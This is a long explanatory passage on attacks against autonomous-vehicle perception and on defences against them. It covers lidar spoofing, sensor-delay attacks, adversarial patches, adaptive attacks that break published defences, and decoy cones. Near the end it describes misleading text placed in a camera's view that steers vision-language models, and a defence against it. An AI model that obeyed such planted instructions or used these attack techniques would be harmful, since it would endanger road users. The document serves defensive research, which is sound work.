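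An attacker can also use a real object to make a phantom more convincing. A camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance. If the camera detects a real car far ahead, false lidar points along the same line can seem to belong to that car, and the camera then appears to confirm a car at the wrong distance. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a 2022 attack of this kind by Hallyburton and colleagues defeated all eight perception algorithms they tried, some using lidar alone and others combining it with a camera.

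Two sensors can disagree without either making an error, because they record the scene at slightly different times. If a lidar scans ten times a second, a car at 65 mph travels nearly 3 m between scans. The same survey describes DejaVu, a 2025 attack that delays one sensor's data. Delaying the lidar data by a single frame reduced a fusion model's average precision, a standard detection score, by 88.5%. A fault in the car's own clocks could presumably do similar damage. The software should check that both sensors recorded the same moment before it treats a disagreement as a sign of a phantom.

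### Adding radar or a thermal camera

Darkness and glare affect radar much less than they affect a camera, so radar could help settle disagreements between the sensors, but only if the fusion model uses this strength.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models that combine camera and radar data, including two object detectors. The strongest vertical motion blur lowered both detectors' average precision by about 25%. Radar attacks had much less effect. Adding false radar points equal to half the number of real ones lowered the scores by about 2% and 7%, and removing 70% of the real points lowered each score by about 3%.

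The models resist false radar points because they usually propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. A false radar point on an empty road matches no proposal, so the model discards it. But if the camera misses an unlit trailer, the model may also discard the radar points from the trailer, even though the car needs radar most when the camera fails.

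The camera results may understate the problem. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and the scores levelled off at nearly the same value under several kinds of heavy blur, possibly because the detectors had lost almost everything in front of the car and the remaining score came from the cameras facing other ways. The radar attacks were fairly crude. They added, removed or shifted points without matching the changes to what the camera recorded, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage.

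Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking the sensors against each other and letting the car fall back on one sensor when another fails badly. To detect the unlit trailer, the model would have to propose an object from radar alone.

Radar can be deceived too. Modas and colleagues describe attacks that hid objects from radar or added false ones, though only against slowly moving vehicles. Cao and colleagues warned in 2021 that changing an object's shape could also alter its radar returns. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that a 2024 study by Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. The two-out-of-three rule would not protect against an object that deceived all three.

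A thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light, could detect a pedestrian on an unlit road. It could also help with mirrors, and Yahia and colleagues suggest thermal imaging as one defence. Ordinary glass blocks most thermal infrared, so the camera would mainly record the temperature of the glass and not the car reflected in it. But a traffic cone that has been outside all night is about as warm as the air around it and may hardly show up in a thermal image. If the car always treated the lack of a thermal detection as evidence that an obstacle was false, it would start to ignore real cones.

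## Training the detector on deceptive examples

The disguised cone showed up in the sensor data, but the detectors missed it. Engineers can try to fix this by training the detector on deceptive examples. Most research on this method deals with disguised objects. The method could also train a detector not to report false objects, but there is much less evidence on how well that works.

### The search and the update

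In ordinary training, a program gives the detector a labelled image and measures the error in its output as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts the detector's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make the loss smaller. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment:

1. The program calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. If the image contains a pedestrian, the detector is now much more likely to miss her.
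2. The program keeps the correct label, "pedestrian", and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.
3. It moves on to the next image and searches again, because the adjusted detector has different weaknesses.

In symbols, the program looks for:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the detector with weights θ, and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of permitted changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. Training searches for the permitted change that maximizes the loss on each image, then updates the weights to minimize the average of these losses.

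The deceptive examples that the detector learns to resist depend on S. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of certain pixels by weights, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Detector A uses 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1, and a pedestrian raises each pixel's brightness by 0.02, which gives a total of 2. Detector B uses ten pixels, each with a weight of 0.5, and a pedestrian raises each pixel's brightness by 0.4, which also gives 2.

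If an attacker may change every pixel by 0.03, he can lower A's total by 3 and hide the pedestrian, but he can lower B's by only 0.15. Adversarial training with this S would therefore favour B. A sticker, however, changes a few pixels by a large amount. If the attacker may change any ten pixels by 1, he can lower B's total by 5 and A's by only 1, so the training would have made the detector easier to fool with a sticker.

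In real networks, adversarial training can also help against kinds of attack it didn't include. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector against strong changes in small patches and faint changes, of at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels, across the whole image. It then tested the detector on people with adversarial patches and on people in patterned clothing designed to hide them. The training hadn't included clothing attacks. Without adversarial training, the detector's average precision was 37% against the patches and 0.2% against one of the clothing patterns. Training on square patches alone left it at 35% and 1.6%. Adding the faint changes raised the scores to 73% and 25%, and concentrating each patch on the areas where the detector was most sensitive raised them to 78% and about 60%.

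A ten-step search adds ten passes through the network to each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Li and colleagues avoid most of the extra computing by calculating the changes to the pixels and the weights in the same pass. Their training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that used only faint changes. The finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

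### Distance, angle and light

An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a road sign can't control the pixels in the car's camera. As the car approaches, the pattern grows, tilts and changes colour with the light. Modas and colleagues explain that designers of physical attacks therefore look for patterns that keep working through such changes. The usual method, expectation over transformation, averages the loss over many simulated views:

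max over δ of E[ L(f(A(x, δ, t); θ), y) ]

In this formula, δ is the printed design, t is a random combination of distance, angle and light, and A is the step that adds the design to the scene x under those conditions.

Suppose one design lowers a stop sign's score from 0.9 to 0.05 at one distance but leaves it at 0.9 at two others, for an average of 0.62. A second design lowers the score to 0.25 at all three distances. If the detector's cut-off is 0.3, the second design hides the sign at every distance, and choosing the design with the lowest average score would select it.

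Even a patch designed this way doesn't work at every distance. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed the sign, misnamed it or placed it badly. The patch had no effect until the camera was about 12 m away. The detector then failed in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all frames between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% of frames within 4 m. Wu and colleagues think the patch had no effect from far away because the camera couldn't capture its pattern well enough, and worked less well up close because very close views were rare among the conditions used to design it.

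Defenders also have to train the detector under varied conditions. If it has trained only on large, bright patches, it may miss a sign with a small, shaded patch. Li and colleagues also vary where the patch sits on the object, because if it were always in the middle, the detector could learn to locate objects by their patches. They leave about half of the objects unpatched so that the detector stays accurate on ordinary ones.

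A defence with a good average score can still do badly at some viewing angles. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of facing the patch head-on, with scores 30–50% lower than at other angles. This weakness matters for cars because road signs normally face the traffic they are meant for.

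### Comparing the defences

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and its benefits may not extend to other kinds of object. Wu and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, which cut the success rate of one attack on stop signs from 73% to 19%. The success rate of an attack on pedestrians fell only from 69% to 68%.

A simpler method is to add known deceptions to the training data, without searching for new ones as the model changes. Zheng and colleagues made 94,000 images by digitally adding 94 kinds of patch to photographs, then used some of them to retrain three programs that find patches. Average precision for detecting people rose by about 15 points. Against a clothing pattern absent from the training data, one program improved from 4% to 71%, but another improved only from 18% to 22%. The learned methods compared with MirrorGuard also had uneven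 results at a mirror angle outside their training range. Adding examples can help a lot with new deceptions, but the retrained program has to be tested on new deceptions to confirm that it has improved.

Another approach is to find suspicious regions of the image and blank them out before the detector runs. A program called SAC does this well for some square patches. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of one attack on traffic lights from 44% to 6%, but it had no effect on the stop-sign attacks. Blanking out regions can also remove real objects. Another program, PAD, was among the best defences on Zheng and colleagues' digital images, but with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches. In a car, this could make the detector miss obstacles, which the defence is meant to prevent. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image.

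Certified defences come with a proof, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes them as having two parts. One makes predictions, and the other calculates a guaranteed minimum for how well those predictions hold up against every patch in a stated set. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) is an early example for programs that give a whole image one label. It covers different parts of the image with masks large enough to hide any patch up to a stated size, then compares the resulting labels.

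*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extends masking to object detection. It divides the image with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it hides one side of the image and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. With 30 lines in each direction, this takes 120 runs, plus one on the whole image. Some of the visible sides will contain none of the attacker's patch, so the attacker can't influence those results. If the detector finds enough of the object there, ObjectSeeker is certain to report a box with the right class that covers at least a stated share of the object.

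This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but it covers only objects that pass the check, and only against a single patch within stated limits on size, shape and position. An earlier certified detector certified only about 30% of objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even against a patch that covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certifies two to six times as many. But the check requires the object's true position, which is known for labelled test images but not for a live scene. A car therefore can't determine whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian in front of it.

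ObjectSeeker is also slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took 97 times as long as the detector alone. On the onboard computer they used, the detector processes about 67 images per second, so with ObjectSeeker it would process about 0.7. A car at 40 km/h would travel 16 m between images.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, randomly generates ten variants of the detector for each frame, so the attacker can't know which ones to fool. It then looks for places where the variants disagree, since a patch rarely fools them all equally. Its training doesn't include any patches.

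The table gives their results for four of these defences on the same images. Accuracy is mean average precision on ordinary images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Guarantee | Accuracy on ordinary images | Time per image | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.562 | 1× | 73% | 69% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | None | 0.539 | 1× | 19% | 68% |
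| Patch removal (SAC) | None | 0.558 | 5.6× | 73% | 64% |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch within stated limits, for objects that pass the check | 0.557 | 97× | 65% | 52% |
| AdROD, ten variants | None | 0.541 | 13× | 20% | 17% |

ObjectSeeker's poor results are consistent with its proof. The patches covered part of the target, which makes certification harder. Wu and colleagues also counted a badly placed box as a successful attack, whereas ObjectSeeker guarantees only that a box will cover part of the object. A badly placed box may be good enough for a car that only has to stop.

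ObjectSeeker also can't prevent a false stop, because it keeps every box the detector finds in the whole image, including false obstacles, and may add others from the halves. AdROD doesn't address false objects either. Wu and colleagues say doing so would need additional mechanisms, such as checking whether the object exists or fits its surroundings.

Newer certified methods reduce some of these drawbacks. *CertMask* (2025) needs less computing to check its guarantee but does not yet handle patches of unknown size. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, a method for programs that label images. HiCert guarantees a warning about a harmful patch rather than a correct label. A warning could be enough for a car, which can slow down and look again.

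### When attackers adapt

The researchers designed the patches in the table to fool the undefended detector, which made them easier to defend against. An adaptive attacker would design a patch to fool the defence as well, and many published defences have failed against such patches.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers worked largely by disrupting the gradient, the calculation that shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. The classifiers were still vulnerable, but the usual attacks could no longer find the weak points. By replacing the disruptive steps with smooth approximations, or averaging over any randomness in the defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr,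 Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the designers had tried to test their defences against attacks tailored to them.

Good evaluations now include attackers who know the defence, which can change the results substantially. In Zheng and colleagues' standard tests, NAPGuard, a patch-removal program, raised one detector's average precision from 46% to 86%. When Li and colleagues adapted their attack to NAPGuard, the program raised the same type of detector from 37% to only 47%. The two studies used different patches, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. But Li and colleagues also adapted two clothing attacks to ten defences that don't use adversarial training, and none scored above 6%. Their own adversarially trained detector scored 60% and 56% against the two attacks.

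Those scores are a big improvement, but they are too low for a car to depend on. A different type of detector given the same training scored only 17% against one of the clothing patterns. Across 80 kinds of everyday object, the original detector scored 38% when each object had a patch covering 1–5% of its box. In all these tests, the attacker could see inside the model. Against two patch attacks designed on an ordinary detector, the trained one scored 86% and 91%.

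Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD using knowledge of its design, but not of the random numbers it would draw. The stop-sign attack's success rate rose from 20% to at most 26%. The small increase is encouraging, but they chose the attacks themselves, and earlier defences based on randomness looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

### Does unsolved robustness rule out learning?

These results might suggest that cars can't learn to resist false obstacles, but the argument needs several premises:

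1. An attacker who knows a detector can still fool it, even after adversarial training.
2. He can do this with physical objects on a road.
3. Fooling the detector makes the car drive wrongly.
4. A car can resist false obstacles only if nobody can fool its detector.

There is strong evidence that detectors remain vulnerable. Whether an attacker can exploit this on a road depends partly on physical limits, since printing loses detail and the attacker can't control the light or the viewing angle. Li and colleagues argue that a defence that works on digital images should therefore work even better in the real world. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but PAD did worse in the real world than its digital results suggested. Despite these limits, the printed patch in Wu and colleagues' test defeated the undefended detector in every frame over a four-metre stretch.

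A car also records many frames, but the same patch causes the detector to miss the stop sign in each of them. The chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is therefore higher than the roughly 8% it would be if each frame had an independent 78% chance of a miss. It is better to use the frames to remember what was there. AdROD has a second mode that tracks objects and generates variants of the detector only if something disappears abruptly for three frames. In the outdoor test, the attack succeeded in about 6% of frames on average in this mode. In simulation at 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops, and the car in this mode rarely missed one.

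Memory helps less against false obstacles, because an attacker can cause a false stop by fooling the detector for only as many frames as it takes the tracker to confirm the object and the planner to brake. Hiding a stop sign requires fooling the detector in nearly every frame until it is too late to brake.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which some attacks fooled the model but failed against the vehicle as a whole, largely because the attackers had ignored practical details such as how quickly the car can brake or steer and where its camera sits. This shows that many published success rates overstate the danger, but it does not show that cars are safe, because future attackers can account for those details.

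A car can resist some false obstacles even if its detector can be fooled. Randomised lidar timing and MirrorGuard stop some deceptions before the detector receives any data, without any training. They don't help when a printed patch hides an object from the detector, because the camera records the patch accurately, but the car may have other evidence that the object exists.

Another flaw in the argument is the assumption that partial resistance is worthless. A defence that reduces successful attacks from 73% to 20% prevents a lot of harm, even if it can't guarantee safety. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a car shouldn't rely on a trained detector as its only protection against an adaptive attacker.

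### The label is already correct

Adversarial training doesn't help a robotaxi when someone puts an ordinary cone in front of it. In the formula, δ is zero because nobody has altered the cone, and the correct label y is "cone". A detector that reports a cone already has a low loss, so training barely changes it. Making the detector more robust would only make it report the cone more reliably.

Labeling some training cones "decoy" can't teach a detector to tell decoys from genuine cones if the two look exactly alike. Suppose a share q of the cones in the training images are decoys, and the detector gives every cone the same probability d of being one. The usual cross-entropy loss then averages −q ln d − (1 − q) ln(1 − d), which is lowest when d equals q, so the detector can at best learn what share of its training cones were decoys.

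Training on decoy cones could do more harm than good if engineers balanced the data by collecting 1,000 images each of real cones and decoys. The detector would then start from a 50% chance that any cone is a decoy. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, the starting odds would be about 10,000 times too high, and modest further evidence could cause the car to ignore a genuine closure. Engineers can correct the odds if they know the true share.

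A cone on the hood is a better candidate for training. "Cone" is the correct label here too, but unlike a cone on the road, this one overlaps the car's own body and moves with it. Engineers could add examples with a second label for whether an object is resting on the car. This is ordinary training and doesn't require searching for damaging changes.

To cover cases like a ring of cones, engineers might extend the search from changing pixels to moving cones around the scene. But adversarial training keeps the correct answer fixed during the search, which makes sense only if no permitted change can alter that answer. A sticker doesn't stop a stop sign from being one, but moving a row of cones across an open lane may mean that the lane is now closed. A car trained to respond the same way before and after the cones moved would learn to ignore roadworks.

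## Recognising obstacles that were not in the training data

A detector's training data can include many pictures of cones, pedestrians and stop signs, but perhaps none of a mattress that has fallen off a truck. The mattress may be an out-of-distribution object, one unlike anything in that data. The car still has to avoid it, and methods for noticing such objects have improved a lot since 2021. Most of them make the car treat more objects as obstacles, which doesn't help when the object is a decoy.

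### Why a detector's confidence is a poor warning

A detector with a fixed list of classes may miss an unfamiliar object because, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *CODA*, training usually treats unknown objects as background. For example, if a training image contains a mattress but the list has no class for it, annotators don't draw a box round it, and training penalises the detector for reporting anything there. The detector therefore gives the next mattress a low score, as it does empty road.

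The detector may also give the object the wrong name. Many detectors calculate a number z for each class and convert the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

Suppose the only classes are car and pedestrian, and an overturned trailer scores 2 for car and 1 for pedestrian. The formula gives it a 73% probability of being a car. That figure compares the scores for car and pedestrian and doesn't measure how much the trailer resembles a car.

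*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never encountered. A common type of network can give very strange objects very high confidence, because the numbers behind the probabilities keep growing as an input moves further from the training data in one direction. If the trailer's numbers were five times as large, at 10 and 5, the probability of "car" would be 99.3%.

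The CODA dataset measures how badly this affects detectors. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes, chosen from more than a million, with nearly 6,000 unusual objects. Most are cones and barriers, which many detectors of the time had no class for. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8%, even though a box in the right place counted whatever its class. The same detector scored 40.4% on ordinary driving images. Average recall is a strict measure because it also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, but even with the loosest fit allowed, the detector found only 23.2% of the unusual objects. These scores are old, and today's detectors may do much better.

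### Scoring how strange each pixel is

Anomaly segmentation marks the parts of an image that don't belong to any known class. In the simplest version, an ordinary segmentation network gives each pixel of a camera image a probability for every class. Each pixel's anomaly score is 1 minus its highest probability. The software flags pixels that score above a threshold and groups neighbouring ones into regions. This method still suffers from overconfidence, so it misses strange objects that the network confidently misclassifies. It also raises false alarms where the network is merely unsure, such as along a kerb.

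The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark tests these methods on two sets of real images and keeps the correct answers private. The anomaly set has 100 images, each with something outside the 19 standard street classes, such as an unusual animal. The obstacle set has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, some of them at night or in snow. The first results include counts for the anomaly set in which a match required more than half overlap. By that measure, the simple score missed 233 of the 262 anomalies and raised 714 false alarms. The best early method, trained on extra images of unfamiliar objects, missed 115 and raised 421 false alarms.

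*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists much better results. In the table, average precision measures how well a method ranks strange pixels above ordinary ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the strange ones.

| Method | Anomaly set: average precision | Anomaly set: false-alarm rate | Obstacle set: average precision | Obstacle set: false-alarm rate |
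|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score (2021 test) | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Best early method (2021 test) | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| UNO | 96.33% | 1.98% | 93.20% | 0.20% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.92% | 4.90% | 95.29% | 0.07% |
| LARAD | 96.59% | 2.51% | 90.61% | 0.07% |

The drop in the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 0.07% matters because ordinary road pixels in the obstacle set outnumber obstacle pixels by about 325 to 1. For every 95 obstacle pixels a method catches, it wrongly flags about 260 road pixels at a rate of 0.8% and about 23 at 0.07%.

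Pixel scores overstate how well these methods perform, though, because a large object contributes many more pixels than a small one. In the *LARAD* table, Mask2Anomaly has an average precision of 93.3% on the obstacle set. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that the same method has an F1 score of 69.8 out of 100 on that set, where F1 counts missed and false regions regardless of their size. On the anomaly set, the best F1 score in that paper's comparison was only 48.7.

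Small leads in such tables mean little. For an older set of 60 road images, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a method called OoDDINO at 95.21%, while Mu and colleagues list it at 87.13%. That 8-point gap is far larger than LARAD's lead over UNO.

LARAD's training is more relevant to decoys than its scores. Earlier researchers often pasted unfamiliar objects into street scenes, so a network could learn to spot the odd texture instead of the hazard. Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by pasting ordinary objects from the background of street scenes onto the road. Their example is a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but hazardous in the lane. Their network still makes mistakes in unfamiliar layouts, and it flagged a carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies.

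A network with this training should flag a prankster's cone even more reliably, because the cone also stands in the lane. The obstacle benchmark counts every object surrounded by road as an obstacle, so it rewards flagging the cone and penalises a method that correctly discounts a decoy.

### Finding the road first

Some methods need no anomaly training. The one that Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, describe looks for the road and then flags whatever interrupts it. It takes a single camera image and gives a general-purpose segmentation model, SAM 2, a few points where the road should be. SAM 2 outputs a number ℓ for each pixel, which is high if the pixel is probably road. The program converts it into a strangeness score:

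s = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ))

A pixel with an ℓ of 4 scores about 0.02, and one with an ℓ of −4 scores about 0.98. The program groups pixels that score above 0.5 into candidate obstacles. A second model estimates depth from the same image, and the program deletes any candidate at almost exactly the same depth as the road around it. This removes many false alarms from manhole covers, shadows and painted markings.

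Its average precision on the obstacle set was 51.3%, well below the trained methods. On a separate set of videos, its F1 score was 2.9 before most of the filtering and 33.7 after it. SAM 2 could already separate strange pixels from road in those videos, so the hard part was rejecting false alarms.

One of those false alarms was the car's own hood, which looks nothing like road. To suppress it, the program deletes any candidate obstacle that touches the bottom edge of the image and covers at least 500 pixels, about the area of a square 22 pixels across. If a cone sat on the hood and its pixels joined the hood's, the filter would probably delete both. It could also delete a child standing against the bumper. Varghese and colleagues argue that real obstacles rarely span the whole image while touching the car, but the rule as they describe it doesn't check an object's width.

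### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Autoware's clustering already finds obstacles without identifying what they are. The method that Li, Chen and colleagues used to find candidates for CODA also removes the ground points from a lidar scan and groups the rest by comparing neighbouring beams. If two beams 0.2° apart both return from about 10 m, the line between the two points is almost at right angles to the beams, so the points probably belong to one surface. If one returns from 10 m and the other from 15 m, the line is only about 0.4° from the longer beam, so the points probably belong to separate objects. The output is a set of boxes, and a car would then have to decide whether any of them lies in its path.

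The full method also uses camera images to discard background and familiar objects. On the part of CODA that it hadn't helped to select, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary detector. But its designers built it to suggest scenes for people to check, so its mistakes matter less than they would in a car. It typically fails because removing the ground, which is meant to clear away things like tin cans and small branches, can also remove low hazards.

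In learned occupancy prediction, a network uses camera images, sometimes with lidar, to estimate which blocks of space around the car are occupied. The planner then avoids those blocks, as it does with an occupancy grid. Lidar can supply the training labels, so nobody has to name the objects. But the network can still miss an object that looks unlike anything it learned to treat as solid.

Results from *CODA* suggest why detecting objects without naming their class isn't enough to find unfamiliar obstacles. Many detectors have an early stage that proposes where there may be an object of any kind. The best of these stages had an average recall of 10.6%, compared with 12.8% for the best complete detector. The early stages had learned what an object looks like from the same labelled cars and pedestrians.

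This research has focused more on cameras than on lidar. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that many lidar studies rely on ordinary driving data and treat its rarer classes as unknown. This is convenient, but detecting a rare type of vehicle may be a much easier test than detecting a mattress.

### Models that describe the scene

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and can answer in words. It is trained on far more than driving data, so it may recognise a mattress even if its training data included no driving examples of one. It could also relate the mattress to the truck in front with an open tailgate, which a pixel score can't express.

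Developers connect these models to driving in different ways. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), the model looks at the front camera image and classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from short lists of categories. Ordinary software then uses those choices to set the car's safety margins. *VLM-CASE* limits the model to categories because such models are better at choosing categories than at estimating precise numbers. For example, a model might correctly report a cone on the hood but badly misjudge the distance to the next cone.

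Another option is to measure how well an image matches a phrase that describes a hazard, and raise an alert if the match is strong enough. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this method. The model shrinks the image first, which can erase a small hazard, and the standard version scores each frame separately. In Denver, a single frame taken after the man had driven off would have shown the cones but not how they got there.

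Understanding a scene doesn't guarantee better driving either. When *Vision and Language* added the model's features to a planner, the planner's results on Waymo's dataset of rare scenarios didn't improve.

### Waymo's test of rare scenarios

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset of that name, which Waymo built from its own driving logs. It has 4,021 short recordings from eight cameras, in categories that include construction, debris and special vehicles. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, Waymo's automatic search picked out 0.1% of the driving as rare, and people kept about 30% of that. Waymo therefore estimates that such scenes make up less than 0.03% of driving, which outsiders can't check without the logs.

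The software has to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. Human raters have scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, with larger deductions for combined faults. A prediction close to a rated path receives that path's score. The score drops quickly as the prediction gets further from the rated path, but never below 4.

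The best score Xu and colleagues report is 7.986, from Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path. Two other models that reason in words scored 7.736 and 7.556, while two that don't scored 7.717 and 7.779, so reasoning alone doesn't explain Poutine's lead. Poutine had also trained with the benchmark's score as its reward.

Waymo's tests of its simplified baseline suggest that training on rare examples helps modestly. Training on the dataset raised the baseline's score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22, and using more cameras and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. The baseline isn't the system in Waymo's robotaxis, so its score is weak evidence of how they drive.

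The scoring makes sense for comparing models, but training a car to maximise it would be dangerous. If a safety fault loses two points and needless braking loses one, the stopping rule gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 2), so the car would stop only if the chance that the obstacle mattered was above a third. The raters' extra deductions would lower that threshold, but probably not close to the 1 in 1,000 used earlier.

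A score that penalises needless braking could reward a car for discounting a decoy, which the anomaly benchmarks can't do. But five seconds of a recording is too short to distinguish a sensible pause from being stuck for an hour in a ring of cones.

### A cone on the hood and a cone beside a manhole

The table gives the likely result of each method for two identical cones, judging from how each method works. Someone has put one cone on a robotaxi's hood as a prank. The other stands on the road beside an open manhole, and whoever put it there has left.

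| Method | Cone on the hood | Cone beside an open manhole |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with a fixed list of classes | Reports a cone | Reports a cone, but has no class for the hole |
| Anomaly segmentation | Flags the cone, or deletes it along with the hood | Flags the cone, and perhaps the hole |
| Class-independent detection | Reports something solid just ahead | Reports something solid, but probably misses the hole |
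| Vision-language model | May recognise that the cone is resting on the car | May infer that the cone marks a hazard |

Improving the first three methods would make cars detect both cones more reliably. That would help at the manhole, but the car with the cone on its hood would still be stuck. To treat the cones differently, the software has to determine why each one is there.

Software could interpret a cone on the car's hood largely from the cone's position. A cone resting on the car can't be marking a hole in the road, so the software could discount it as a sign of a closure, although the cone might still fall off or block a sensor.

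The manhole is harder because the cone may be the car's best evidence of the hole. Suppose the hole is 60 cm across and 20 m away, and the lidar is 2.2 m above the road. A beam that just clears the near edge drops only 6.6 cm before it reaches the far side:

0.6 × 2.2 / 20 = 0.066 m

The lowest points the lidar can record in the hole are therefore less than 7 cm below the road, and a program that removes ground points could easily discard them. A camera at the same height views the hole at the same shallow angle. Waymo's simplified baseline combines the pictures from all eight cameras into one image of 768 by 768 pixels. If each camera gets an equal share of that image and covers 50° vertically, the hole is about one pixel tall.

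This weakens an otherwise sensible test for decoys, which is to look for a trench, a work crew or some other reason for the cone. If the car could spot an open manhole from 20 m only 20% of the time, failing to spot one would multiply the odds that the road is harmless by just 1.25. At 5 m, the beam drops 26 cm across the hole, so the car has a much better view. If it could then spot a hole 95% of the time, a clear view of unbroken road would multiply those odds by about 20. That is useful evidence, but the car would need a factor of ten million to ignore a cone when only 1 in 10,000 is a decoy.

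A vision-language model could combine this with other clues, but its written explanation doesn't prove that its conclusion is correct. If it labels 1% of genuine cones "probably a prank", it has the same base-rate problem as any other classifier with that error rate.

### Text that the model treats as an instruction

A model that can read text may also follow it as an instruction. This is often desirable, since a car should follow a temporary sign that directs it round a roadblock. But anyone can put text where a camera will record it, and the image doesn't show whether they had the authority to do so.

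*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on text that conflicted with the user's instructions. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that an appliance was out of use, and some was misleading. Most of the models could read the text reliably, but several largely ignored it when they made a plan, including the useful warnings. Others were more responsive but also followed more of the misleading text. In most cases, the misleading text influenced the plans more than the helpful text did.

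The main results come from image editing and simulated household tasks, so they don't give a failure rate for cars. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the difficulty applies to driving as well, because a car will miss a real detour sign if it ignores all text and follow a prankster's sign if it obeys all text.

The consequences of one misreading can also build up as a car drives. *ICR-Drive* (2026) makes this point about driving models that take instructions in words, where a misunderstanding can grow into a failed route or a traffic violation. The paper concerns instructions given directly to the model, but a misleading sign could presumably have the same effect.

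Chang and colleagues propose dividing the work among three models. The first lists the instructions it finds in the scene, the second judges whether they should override the user's request, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, six of the seven models tested followed at least 90% of the helpful text and no more than about 3% of the misleading text. The seventh followed 38% of the helpful text.

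The defence did well partly because the messages in the tests differed in content. A notice that forbids changes to a picture is easy to distinguish from a request for an unsafe edit. The paper's driving example is harder. The same words, "TURN RIGHT", appear on a sign that leads round a roadblock, on one that is irrelevant to the trip, and on one that sends the car off a cliff. The second model can't separate these by their wording, so it has to check the instruction against the rest of the scene, starting with whether there is any road to the right.

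## Responding to a real obstacle placed to stop the car

When someone sets a cone in front of a robotaxi and the perception stack reports it correctly, the planner has to decide how to respond. Researchers have tested whether planners wrongly stop for objects that leave plenty of room to pass. They seem to have paid much less attention to how a car should free itself when the object does block its path.

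### Stopping for objects beside the road

Wan and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a planner gives up even though the road is clear. They considered only ordinary objects that an attacker could leave or bring near the road, such as a box, a parked bicycle or another car. They gave the planner the true type, size and position of every object, so any bad decision had to come from the planner.

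A collision is easy to recognise, but no rulebook defines an overcautious stop. The researchers therefore wrote "planning invariants", which state when a planner should not give up a manoeuvre. Each one names a driving situation, sets conditions on the surrounding objects and says what the car should keep doing. For following a lane, the invariant is roughly:

if every static object is completely outside the lane, and every other vehicle is behind the car or in another lane, and every pedestrian is off the road and not heading for it, then don't stop

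The conditions are strict so that a planner that stops when all of them hold has almost certainly made a false stop. A planner that passes the test may still be too cautious in messier scenes.

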